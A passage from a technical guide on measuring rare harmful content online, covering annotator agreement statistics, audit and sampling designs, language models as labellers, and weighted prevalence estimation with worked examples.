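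Kappa can also change with the share of harmful posts, even when the labellers' error rates stay the same. Suppose two labellers each miss 10% of harmful posts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. In a sample that is 30% harmful, they agree on 92% of posts and kappa is 0.80. In a random slice that is 0.2% harmful, they agree on 96% and kappa is 0.07. About nine in ten of their flags in the random slice are wrong, which would also inflate an estimate of prevalence. A kappa from an enriched sample therefore doesn't show how reliable the labels on the random slice are.

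For their pooled tweets, Rahman and colleagues report raw agreement of 72% and a Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two labellers) of 0.16. They point out that skewed classes lower kappa, and also report a value of 0.58 for Gwet's AC1, a measure that is more reliable when one class is rare.

The three figures are consistent if about 21% of the individual labels were "hateful". At that rate, chance alone would produce 67% agreement under kappa's assumptions but only about 33% under AC1's, so agreement on the many tweets that everyone finds harmless raises AC1 more than kappa. Positive agreement would be only about a third. The low kappa therefore reflects serious disagreement about which tweets were hateful, and the AC1 of 0.58 overstates how reliably the labels identify them.

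The team also checked whether each labeller's answers were consistent. Labellers answered questions about a tweet's language and target before giving a verdict, and the verdict matched those answers 94.5% of the time. This is some evidence that they weren't clicking at random, though someone who answered "no" to everything would also be consistent.

When positives are very rare, kappa becomes unstable as well as low, because a few posts can change it a lot. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, had three people label 766 Reddit posts about AI for toxicity. In communities for arguing about AI, where about 30% of posts were toxic, Fleiss's kappa was 0.69. In general AI communities, where the rate was 4.4% as estimated with a language model, the team reported only raw agreement, which was 97.7%.

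High raw agreement is weak evidence that annotators agree on the rare class. Tonneau and colleagues report that all three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of the random tweets in HateDay. The remaining 6.6% is roughly nine times the average share of hateful tweets, so the annotators could have disagreed on every hateful tweet and still reached 93.4%.

### Mixed batches and reference posts

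Labellers shouldn't see the scores or know which band a post came from. If they see that a post is "92% likely to be hateful", they may defer to the model and repeat its mistakes. The queue shouldn't be sorted by score either, because the order reveals nearly as much.

Mixing the score bands within each batch gives every labeller a similar background to judge against. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* describes how the Measuring Hate Speech project did this. The team arranged comments in groups of four spread across the score bands and put each group into four batches. Each batch held five of these groups and six reference comments, chosen to cover six levels of the team's scale. Each labeller therefore read 26 comments, ranging from friendly to violent, and the batches overlapped enough to link all 11,143 labellers.

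Those links let the team estimate how severe each labeller was. Their model gives the odds that labeller *j* picks answer *k* over the next lower answer, for comment *n* and question *i*:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on that question, α is the labeller's reluctance to give high ratings, and τ is the size of the step between the two answers. If one labeller's α is 1 higher than another's, their odds of choosing the higher answer for the same comment are 2.7 times lower. The model can use α to correct the score of a comment that happened to get four strict labellers. But it gives each labeller a single α, so it can't correct for one whose standards drift during the session.

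Reference posts can reveal whether labellers' standards are drifting. The builder agrees on labels for a set of posts in advance, including several near the boundary between harmful and harmless, and regularly inserts them among the posts to be labelled. If labellers called 40% of the borderline posts harmful in the first week and 55% in the fourth, their standards have probably changed. Using several interchangeable sets makes it harder for labellers to recognise the posts and repeat their old answers.

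Some of the reference posts should be extreme. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reviews one explanation for the widening effect, that people judge an item by its rank among recent items and by its place between the most extreme ones. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which making the rare category's examples more extreme reduced or removed the effect. Including a few unmistakable threats in every batch might therefore help keep annotators' standard for harm steady, though the experiment did not involve labelling posts.

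Adding six reference posts for every 20 new comments raises the labelling bill by 30%, so a team that only wants to watch for drift might add one for every 20. Posts from the random slice should go through the same mixed batches. If they have a separate queue, any difference between the two sets of labels could come from the queue.

### OpenAI's label audit

Random audits, like raw agreement, are misleading when harmful posts are rare. If an expert rechecks 100 random posts and 99 are harmless, a labeller who never flags anything scores 99%. Markov and colleagues found random audits of little use for this reason, so they checked two groups in each category: 10 random posts that labellers had marked as undesired, and 10 to which the model gave a probability above 50%. The first group shows how often labellers' flags are wrong, and the second gives an idea of what they miss. The researchers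 treated the auditor's labels as correct and computed an F1 score for each category.

With eight categories, an audit takes at most 160 posts, and scoring each category separately shows which rule a labeller has misunderstood. Ten posts are enough to catch a labeller who has the rule backwards but too few for a precise error rate. If the auditor agrees with 8 of 10 labels, the true agreement rate could be from 44% to 97%. The audit also can't find harmful posts that both the labeller and the model missed. To find those, the builder needs to recheck some low-scoring posts that labellers called harmless.

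The team met regularly to discuss posts on which labellers and auditors disagreed, and added the results to the instructions as examples. To find mistakes in the finished training data, they split it in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other. They then audited a random sample of the posts where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged posts. This method finds isolated mistakes with little human effort, but it can't find an error that is repeated throughout both halves, because both models will have learned it.

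### Language models as labellers

When a language model receives each post in a separate request, it has no earlier posts for comparison, so neither the order of posts nor the share of harmful ones can affect its labels. Both could matter when a request contains several posts. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language in twelve task designs, with tweets shown one at a time or in fixed batches of six. The batches were random, so the design didn't deliberately vary their share of hateful tweets. The test with borderline posts in two kinds of batch also works for models and costs very little.

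Albrecht and Spektor varied the mix for a much simpler system, a tiny neural network trained on a sequence of numbers. When one category became rare, the network leaned towards the common one, which is the opposite of what people do without feedback, and it found only 61% of the rare items. The network is too unlike a modern language model for this result to predict how one would behave.

Language models now agree fairly well with human labellers on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the same rules as their human labellers and compared the models' labels with the humans' final ones. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, had a kappa of 0.72, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 79%. GPT-5-mini found 98% of the toxic posts, but half its flags were wrong. GLM-4-32B labelled 89% of posts correctly but found only 38% of the toxic ones. A model that flagged nothing would have been right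 on 85% of posts, because that many were harmless.

Overall agreement can also hide a consistent bias. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models' labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. When the researchers reran a sample in a later batch, only 2.4% of Haiku's labels changed, so it made mostly the same mistakes each time.

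This bias matters in searches for threats or harassment, which are usually addressed to somebody. A scoring model will fill the top bands with posts that say "you", and a language model may then label too many of them harmful. Running the language model twice, or comparing it with another model that has the same bias, wouldn't expose the problem. People need to label some of the same posts, including harmless ones that address the reader directly.

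### Labellers' exposure to harmful posts

Reading this material can hurt people. Rahman and colleagues knew of no research on how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators in particular, but they cite a report of nightmares and overwhelming feelings among people who labelled news articles. They also cite studies that link repeated exposure to hate speech with low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma.

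Enrichment makes the work much shorter, but labellers see harmful posts more often. Suppose a labeller reads 100 posts an hour. Finding 1,513 harmful posts in the invented corpus would take about 7,600 hours if the posts were chosen at random, with one harmful post every five hours. Finding the same number in the enriched sample takes 100 hours, at 15 an hour, and a labeller who read only posts from the top band would see 50 an hour. Labellers read the same number of harmful posts in total, unless the builder uses the saved hours to find more.

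Mixed batches help here too, because they keep anyone from spending a whole shift on posts from the top band. The builder can also spread the work over more people, limit daily hours, and let labellers refuse a category without losing pay.

A third label is unnecessary when the first two labellers agree, because it can't change the majority. At the 72% agreement that Rahman and colleagues report, asking for a third label only when the first two differ would cut the number of labels by 24%. It would cut readings of hateful tweets by only about a sixth, because labellers disagree more often on those.

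Language models can take over much more of the reading, but people will then mostly read posts that are being audited or are in dispute. They will have fewer posts to read, but those posts will be harder to judge and more often disturbing, so a daily target set for ordinary posts would be too high.

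## Estimating how common the content is

The share of positives in an enriched sample depends on how the builder chose the posts, so it doesn't show how common harmful content is in the corpus. In the invented corpus of 40 million posts, 0.2% are positive. Labelling 2,500 posts from each of the four bands gives a sample that is 15% positive. Neyman allocation gives 2.6%, a random draw from the top 1% gives 14%, and the 10,000 highest-scoring posts give at least 50%. Comparing samples from different months doesn't reliably show whether harmful content is becoming more common either, because a better scoring model raises the share of positives even if people post no more threats than before.

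Adding up the scores as if they were probabilities can be just as misleading. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) simulated 20,000 items, 20% of them positive, and adding up the scores gave an estimate of 39.7%. They labelled up to 200 items from each of ten score bands and fitted a curve to estimate how likely an item with a given score was to be positive. With these corrected probabilities, the estimate averaged 20.4%.

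### Weighting each positive

The standard solution weights each labelled positive by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if post *i* is positive and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The estimated number of positives in the corpus is the sum of *y*ᵢ/πᵢ over the labelled posts.

This works because each positive adds 1 to the estimate on average. For example, a positive with a 1 in 144 chance of selection adds 144 if it is selected and nothing otherwise. The average estimate therefore equals the true total, even if the scoring model is poor or biased, as long as every post has a known chance of selection above zero. Statisticians call this method of estimation the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952.

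With 2,500 labels from each band of the invented corpus, the calculation looks like this:

| Band | Weight | Positives expected in the sample | Estimated positives in the corpus | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 16 | 1,250 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Next 0.9% | 144 | 250 | 36,000 | 2,160 |
| Next 9% | 1,440 | 12.5 | 18,000 | 5,080 |
| Bottom 90% | 14,400 | 0.42 | 6,000 | 9,290 |
| Total | | 1,513 | 80,000 | 10,800 |

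Dividing 80,000 by 40 million gives the correct prevalence of 0.2%. If the builder doesn't know the size of the corpus, they can divide by the sum of the weights of all the labelled posts, including the harmless ones.

To estimate prevalence by views, the builder multiplies each post's weight by its views, in both the total for positives and the total for all posts. This can make the estimate very unstable. For example, a positive from the bottom band with 50,000 views would add 720 million views to the total for positives.

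### Combining a random slice with an enriched sample

A post can enter the labelled set by more than one route. In *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians*, Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues (2019) planned to label 215,000 tweets from 2017, drawn at random within each day, plus 60,000 that a simple classifier had flagged, so a tweet the classifier flagged could come from either group.

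They solved this by calculating the weights from counts, dividing each day-and-flag combination's share of all tweets by its share of the labelled tweets. If flagged tweets made up 3% of a day's traffic but 24% of that day's labelled tweets, each flagged tweet would get a weight of 0.03/0.24, or 0.125, and each unflagged tweet would get 0.97/0.76, or about 1.28. This is sound as long as tweets with the same day and flag are chosen for labelling at random. One printed formula needs correcting, because it divides a day's flagged tweets by all the flagged tweets of the year instead of by all that day's tweets.

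A builder who also has a separate random slice can add a post's chances of selection for the two samples, which is accurate enough when both are small. Suppose the slice holds 2,000 posts from the invented corpus. A post in the bottom band then has a chance of 2,500/36,000,000 plus 2,000/40,000,000, and its weight falls from 14,400 to about 8,400. Weighting the two samples separately and adding the results would count the whole corpus twice.

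### Precision of the three designs

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over repeated samples. To get the standard error of the total, the builder squares the standard error of each band, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum.

| Design, 10,000 labels | Positives expected | Standard error, as a share of the true total | Random labels needed for the same precision |
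|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20 | 22% | 10,000 |
| 2,500 from each band | 1,513 | 13.5% | 27,000 |
| Neyman allocation | 262 | 10.6% | 45,000 |

Equal allocation yields 76 times as many positives as a random sample but reduces the error by less than half, because about three-quarters of the variance comes from the bottom band.

### Samples with no positives from the bottom band

With equal allocation, about two samples in three contain no positive from the bottom band. If the other bands turn out as expected, such a sample gives a slightly low estimate of 74,000. About 27% of samples contain exactly one, which raises the estimate by 14,400 to 88,400. The remaining 7% contain two or more and give at least 102,800.

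The confidence interval can also mislead. Builders estimate the standard error from the same labels, so a band with no positives in its sample appears to have no variation. The 95% interval is about 63,000 to 85,000 when the bottom band's sample contains no positives, but 58,000 to 119,000 when it contains one. The interval is narrower in the first case even though the sample gives less information about where the missing positives are. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly redrawing from the labelled posts, has the same problem because redrawing from 2,500 harmless posts can never produce a harmful one.

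If all 2,500 items labeled from the bottom band are harmless, the 3/*n* rule still allows a rate of up to 0.12% there, or 43,000 positives. It is more honest to report the two bands separately, with about 74,000 positives in the top 10% of scores and between 0 and 43,000 in the rest. With Neyman allocation, the bottom-band sample contains no positives less often, about 40% of the time, and each positive found there has a smaller weight, about 6,600.

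### Hard cut-offs

Sampling only above a cut-off reduces this noise, but the estimate then leaves out any positives below the cut-off. If the builder uses all 10,000 labels on the top 1%, each labelled post has a weight of 40, and the expected 1,400 positives give an estimate of 56,000. The 95% interval, from about 53,000 to 59,000, is much narrower than the interval from four bands, but it excludes the true figure of 80,000.

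As with the Claude screener, weighting can't fix this, and more labels only narrow the interval around 56,000. The estimate is correct for posts above the cut-off, so the builder can report it as a minimum for the corpus.

That minimum is unreliable for tracking trends. If a new scoring model moves another 16,000 of the existing positives above the cut-off, the estimate rises from 56,000 to 72,000, and harmful content seems to have grown by 29%. The builder could divide the estimate by the filter's recall, but a recall rate measured on other data may not hold for this corpus. Even a modest random sample from below the cut-off is better, because the sampled posts can be weighted to represent all the posts the filter excluded.

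### Pinterest's daily sample

Companies say little about how they measure prevalence. In 2023, Wei and colleagues could find only Facebook, YouTube and Snap publishing prevalence figures, and Facebook's exact method was unclear. Facebook said that it sampled by views, so a post's chance of being selected was proportional to its views. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels confidential but has published its method in detail.

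Dobi and colleagues measure the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. Their system gives item *j* a selection weight based on its views *C*ⱼ and its risk score *s*ⱼ:

*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ^ν × (*s*ⱼ^γ + ε)

An item's chance of being picked on any one draw is *w*ⱼ divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and the score, respectively, affect that chance. Every item has the same chance if both are 0, and the chance depends only on views if ν is 1 and γ is 0. Pinterest sets both to 1, so doubling either the views or the score roughly doubles the chance. The small constant ε is a floor that keeps an item eligible even if its score is close to zero. Items without a score, which are often new, get a substitute score such as the day's median.

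A day's traffic can include tens of millions of items, so the system draws its sample in a single pass:

1. For each item, it draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and calculates a key, −log(*U*)/*w*ⱼ.
2. It keeps the items with the smallest keys, up to the day's label budget, and discards the rest as it goes.
3. It saves the largest key it kept, τ, which gives each item's approximate inclusion probability as 1 − exp(−*w*ⱼτ).

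Suppose two images with 1,000 views each have scores of 0.9 and 0.01. Their weights are about 900 and 10. If the random number drawn for each is 0.5, their keys are 0.00077 and 0.069, so the higher-scoring image is far more likely to stay in the sample. With τ at 0.0001, their inclusion probabilities would be 8.6% and 0.1%.

To estimate prevalence, the system divides each sampled item's views by its chance of being drawn, then divides the sum for the violating items by the sum for all the items. At Pinterest's settings, the views cancel out because they raise an item's importance and its chance of selection equally, so each item's weight is proportional to 1/(*s*ⱼ + ε). For example, a sample might contain four images with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, of which the first two are violations. Ignoring ε, their weights are 1.25, 2, 10 and 20. The estimated prevalence is 3.25/33.25, or about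 10%, although half the sampled images are violations.

If *a*ᵢ is the amount that a sampled item counts for, *y*ᵢ its label and θ the estimated prevalence, the standard error is approximately:

√(Σ *a*ᵢ²(*y*ᵢ − θ)²) / Σ *a*ᵢ

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The team also bootstraps the day's sample and looks for individual items that change the estimate a lot, since a few heavily weighted positives can dominate a day's estimate.

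The system can use one sample for many breakdowns because it stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the site and age of the content. To estimate prevalence in one country, it uses only the views from that country and keeps each item's original probability of selection.

To track trends, the team averages the estimates over seven days. If the daily interval is plus or minus 10% of the prevalence and each day's error is independent, comparing two weeks should usually detect a change of about 7.6%. In typical configurations, the team can detect weekly changes of 6% with 50,000 labels a day in one policy area, 6.5% with 100,000 in a second and 5% with 10,000 in a third. These are best cases, because errors on neighbouring days are often related. In many areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of topics move the daily figure more than sampling error does, and extra labels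 don't help with either.

### How strongly to favour high scores

Using the score gave Pinterest's samples 6 to 11 times as many positives, but more positives don't always make an estimate more precise. Dobi and colleagues tested this on a simulated population of 300,000 items with a prevalence of about 0.5%. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each setting.

Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At 4, a fifth of the sample was positive, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few low-scoring positives largely determined the estimate. A positive with a score of 0.3 counts three times as much as one with a score of 0.9 when γ is 1, but 81 times as much when γ is 4.

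A very low floor can cause the same trouble. In the simulation, the floor ε was one in a million, so a positive with a score near zero would have had an enormous weight. With a floor of 0.01, no item would count more than about 100 times as much as the highest-scoring items, but more labels would go to low-scoring items.

The team also tested what happens when the scoring model gets worse, for example because users have changed their language. The team redrew the scores to separate positives from negatives less well and left the labels unchanged. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. The intervals widened by 27% with moderate damage to the scores and 63% with severe damage, but were still slightly narrower than with selection by views alone. Whenever Pinterest replaces its scoring model, the team runs the measurement with both the old and new scores and checks that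 the estimates agree.

### Effective sample size

Pinterest's dashboards also show the effective sample size, a measure from the statistician Leslie Kish of how much precision uneven weights cost:

(Σ *a*ᵢ)² / Σ *a*ᵢ²

If every item counts equally, the effective sample size is the actual number of items. For the four images above, it is 2.2. In the simulation, it was 43% of the actual sample size with γ = 1, 8% with γ = 2 and about 1% with γ = 4.

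Kish's effective sample size can understate how precisely a sample estimates harmful content. With 2,500 labels from each band of the invented corpus, 10,000 in all, the effective sample size is 3,056, but the estimate is as precise as one from 27,000 random posts. Kish's formula depends only on how uneven the weights are. In a well-enriched sample, the largest weights fall almost entirely on harmless posts, where they add little error to an estimate of harmful ones. The formula does give the right answer for a category unrelated to the score. If someone later used the same 10,000 posts to estimate how many mention football, the sample would be worth about 3,056 random ones.

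Dobi and colleagues give a rough planning rule in which the standard error is the square root of the ratio of prevalence to effective sample size. They limit it to weights that aren't too variable. This limit matters because in the invented corpus the rule predicts an error of 40% of the true total, three times the actual error. It also helps to track the number of positives, which fell by more than half in the test with damaged scores while the effective sample size hardly changed.

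### False positives in the labels

So far the calculations have treated every label as correct. Suppose the labeller has a recall of *r* and a false positive rate of *f*, which is the share of harmless posts that it labels harmful. If the true prevalence is θ, the measured prevalence is:

*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

If 0.1% of posts are harmful, a labeller with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% will label about 0.19% of posts as harmful. That estimate is nearly double the true prevalence, even though the labeller is right about 99.9% of harmless posts. Missed positives matter much less, since a recall of 90% can lower the estimate by at most a tenth.

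Enrichment concentrates this problem in a few labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, labellers would wrongly flag two or three of the 2,500 posts from the bottom band, and each mistake would add 14,400 false positives to the estimated total. Labellers will have flagged only about 17 posts in the lower two bands combined, so an expert can easily recheck them all. At Pinterest, when an alert fires, experts review the positives that influenced the estimate most. A builder should recheck in every round, because rechecking only after a surprising rise would lower high estimates without correcting low ones.

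Changing the labeller can also change the estimate, even if the content stays the same. Pinterest compared several language models with a single human reviewer on posts already labelled by experts. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's false positive rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 2.7 points lower. The gaps would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, since test sets like this may contain more hard cases, but at a prevalence of 0.1% even much smaller gaps would matter. Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. Anyone comparing those figures with earlier ones would want to see both methods applied to the same posts.

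### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the builder knows the labeller's error rates, they can reverse their effect. The measured prevalence *m* equals *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ), which is the same as *f* + (*r* − *f*)θ. Subtracting *f* and dividing by *r* − *f* gives:

θ = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In the invented corpus, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% give a measured prevalence of 0.28%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives the true prevalence of 0.2%.

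The correction fails when *r* equals *f*, because the labeller is then as likely to flag a harmless post as a harmful one and its labels carry no information. When the two are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability when language models do the labelling.

With rare content, the more common problem is that nobody knows *f* precisely enough. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey of pregnant women and girls in East Africa. Of the 225 who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About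 four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating *f* from only 32 uninfected people.

Harmful posts are much rarer than that. If experts recheck 1,000 harmless posts and find that the labeller wrongly flagged one, the estimated false positive rate *f* is 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. That uncertainty alone would give a corrected prevalence estimate of 0.2% a standard error of at least 0.11 percentage points. Reducing the standard error of *f* to 0.01 percentage points would require rechecking about 100,000 harmless posts, ten times the labelling budget in the example.

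The corrected figure is negative whenever the measured prevalence is lower than the estimated *f*. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say this happens often. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false positive rate for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected values were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. That is reasonable for one estimate, but an average of many such estimates will be too high, because setting negative values to zero shrinks the downward errors and leaves the upward ones unchanged. The paper's method for computing intervals is more worth copying, since each round of its bootstrap also redraws the error rates.

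When a sample is enriched, the labeller's error rates need the same sampling weights as the labels. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in the top band, 1% in the next, 0.1% in the third and 0.01% in the bottom band. Over the whole corpus, that is a false positive rate of 0.03%. If the builder counts mistakes among the harmless posts in the equal sample without weighting them, the rate appears to be 1%, and subtracting that from a measured prevalence of 0.21% gives a negative number. Dobi and colleagues ensure that the same weights apply by drawing the posts for human checking with the same procedure as the main sample.

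They also publish the uncorrected figure most of the time, and apply the correction only when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the labeller's bias is nearly as large as the changes they want to detect. For a builder with 10,000 labels, rechecking the few positives in the low bands is likely to help more than applying the formula.

### Correcting a model's labels one post at a time

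There is another way to use an imperfect language model, which doesn't require its error rates. The model predicts a label for every post in the corpus, and people label a sample. The builder adds up the predictions and then corrects the total with the mistakes that people found, each weighted by one over its inclusion probability. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) sets out a version that Zrnic and Candès published in 2024. With *h*ᵢ as the prediction for post *i*, the estimated number of positives is:

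Σ *h*ᵢ over all posts + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)/πᵢ over labelled posts

If the model flags too many posts, the correction is negative on average and cancels the excess. If the human labels are correct, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the model is.

The model improves precision only if it makes fewer mistakes than there are positives. In the bottom band of the invented corpus, a model that misses a fifth of the 6,000 positives and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless posts makes about 4,800 mistakes. This barely improves precision, because each mistake in the sample still counts for 14,400. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, the model makes about 1,560 mistakes, and the band's standard error is roughly half what it would be without the model, 4,700 instead of 9,300. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a number chosen to reduce the variance, so a poor model has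 less influence.

A model trained on the human labels will look too accurate on the posts it was trained on. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) deals with this by making the prediction for each sampled text with a model trained on other texts. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) goes further by updating its predictions as labels arrive. It uses these predictions to choose which posts to label next and to adjust the estimate.

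Anyone considering a more elaborate sampling method should first compare it with sampling from ordinary score bands. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) shows that active selection methods can look worthwhile compared with uniform sampling, but less so compared with a sample spread proportionally over ten score bands. The comparison should also count any labels the method used in a pilot.

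### Reusing the estimate in later months

Labelling a new sample every month is expensive, so builders may want to apply what they learned from one sample to later posts. Wu and Resnick did this with comments on news stories. They had people label a sample of comments from August 2021, related the labels to Perspective's scores, and used the scores to estimate the toxic share for each week of 2022. Over the year, they estimated that 12.9% of the comments on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit were toxic.

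Any such estimate rests on an assumption about what stays the same. One option is that a post with a given score remains as likely to be harmful as before. Another is that harmful posts keep their usual spread of scores, and harmless posts keep theirs, while the mix of the two changes. Wu and Resnick simulated both situations and tried both assumptions in each:

| What really stayed the same | Scoring model | True prevalence | Estimate assuming stable chance of harm at each score | Estimate assuming stable spread of scores |
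|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Spread of scores | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Chance of harm at each score | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Chance of harm at each score | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

A wrong assumption can distort the estimate almost without limit when the scoring model is weak, but a strong model keeps the error small. Both assumptions also require using the same version of the model throughout, and Perspective's users couldn't be sure they were.

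For rare content, an estimate that assumes a stable chance of harm at each score can understate a sharp increase. Suppose the number of harmful posts in the invented corpus doubles to 160,000 and their scores have the same spread as before. The number of posts above the top cut-off rises from 40,000 to 60,000, and a builder who still assumes that half of them are harmful counts 30,000 positives there instead of 40,000. Across all four bands, the estimate rises by only 17%, to about 94,000, although the true number has doubled. Labelling 200 new posts from the top band would be enough to reveal the problem, because about 67% of them would be harmful instead of the assumed 50%.

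## Class balance and predicted probabilities in training

In the equal sample from the invented corpus, 15.1% of the 10,000 labelled posts are positive, compared with only 0.2% of the traffic that a classifier trained on them will run on. The standard formula for lowering the classifier's predicted probabilities is right if somebody chose the training posts by their labels. If a scoring model chose them by their text, the probabilities may already be correct, though many builders would expect them to be far too high. Applying the formula would then make them too low.

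The formula lowers every prediction without changing the order of the posts, so a builder who only wants the 1,000 most suspicious posts can ignore it. The formula matters when the builder uses the probability itself to decide what to do with a post. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best decision has the lowest expected cost. If missing a threat costs 20 times as much as reviewing a harmless post, the builder should review every post with at least a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being a threat.

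### Selection by label

Suppose a builder has a million labelled posts, 2,000 of them positive. To balance the set, the builder keeps all the positives and a random 11,200 of the 998,000 negatives, or about one in 89. Positives now make up 15.1% of the set. For every kind of text, harmless examples have become 89 times scarcer relative to harmful ones, so the classifier will learn odds of harm that are 89 times too high. (The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm.)

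Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that a post with text *x* is positive are:

[P(*x* | positive) / P(*x* | negative)] × [share of positives / share of negatives]

Discarding negatives at random doesn't change the first fraction. The second rises from 0.002/0.998, or 0.0020, to 0.151/0.849, or 0.178, which is 89 times as high. If τ is the real share of positives and *ȳ* is their share in the training set, the correction is:

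correct log-odds = predicted log-odds − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*))]

Here the builder subtracts 4.49, the natural logarithm of 89, from the log-odds of each prediction. A prediction of 50% becomes 1.1%, 90% becomes 9.2%, and 98.9% becomes 50%. King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) recommends this kind of sampling for studying events such as wars, which occurred in 1,042 of its 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries. In a logistic regression, only the intercept needs correcting.

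Copying the positives or giving them more weight in training raises the predicted odds in the same way and needs the same kind of correction.

The formula assumes that the positives and negatives in the training set are each typical of their class. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) describes one classifier of police reports that fits this assumption well and another that may not. The first was trained on all 15,000 reports of incitement against an ethnic group and a random 30,000 reports of other crimes. For the second, a broader hate-crime classifier, the negatives combined 58,881 reports known not to be hate crimes with 50,000 random reports of other crimes. Dividing the odds by a single number can correct them only if both kinds of negative are over-represented to the same degree.

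King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country. The patients also differ from the healthy group in having sought medical care. Training a classifier on positives from user reports and randomly chosen negatives risks the same mistake, because the classifier may learn what makes people report a post.

Balancing the classes often isn't worthwhile. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained medical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with the classes balanced one to one. The retrained models ranked patients no better than the originals, and their probabilities were less accurate. In an enriched sample, the builder has already paid to label the negatives, so discarding them saves no money.

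### Selection by score

The equal sample differs from the balanced one because nobody knew the labels when choosing the posts. Let π(*x*) be the chance of drawing a post with text *x*. Harmful and harmless posts with that text have the same chance, so drawing them doesn't change their ratio:

P(positive | *x*, drawn) = π(*x*) × P(positive | *x*) / π(*x*) = P(positive | *x*)

In this situation, called covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but the probability that a given text is harmful doesn't. King and Zeng likewise note that random sampling within categories of the inputs requires no change to the model.

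The sample contains 15.1% positives only because it has so many posts from the top band. Within each band, the expected share of positives is the same as in the corpus:

| Band | Share positive in the corpus and the sample | Prediction after the mistaken correction | Positives this implies in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 50% | 1.1% | 440 |
| Next 0.9% | 10% | 0.12% | 450 |
| Next 9% | 0.5% | 0.006% | 200 |
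| Bottom 90% | 0.017% | 0.0002% | 70 |
| Whole corpus | 0.2% | 0.003% | 1,160 |

The corpus contains 80,000 positives. The predicted probability for a post with a 50% chance of being a threat would fall to 1.1%, below the 4.8% cut-off, so nobody would review it.

Some projects select posts by both score and label. If the builder draws the equal sample by score and then discards negatives until half the set is positive, only the discarding needs a correction. It leaves 1,513 of 8,487 negatives, so the predicted odds should be divided by 5.6. Applying the formula to the whole change in the share of positives, from 0.2% to 50%, would wrongly divide the odds by 499.

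### When the classifier has less information than the scoring model

The probabilities stay correct only if the classifier can use everything that influenced the draw. A very simple classifier that only checks whether a post contains the word "kill" can't do this. Suppose the word appears in 10,000 posts in the top band, half of them threats, and in 360,000 posts in the third band, such as "this commute will kill me", none of them threats. In the corpus, 1.4% of posts with the word are threats. The equal sample would contain about 625 of the top-band posts and 250 of the third-band posts, so the classifier would learn a rate of 36%.

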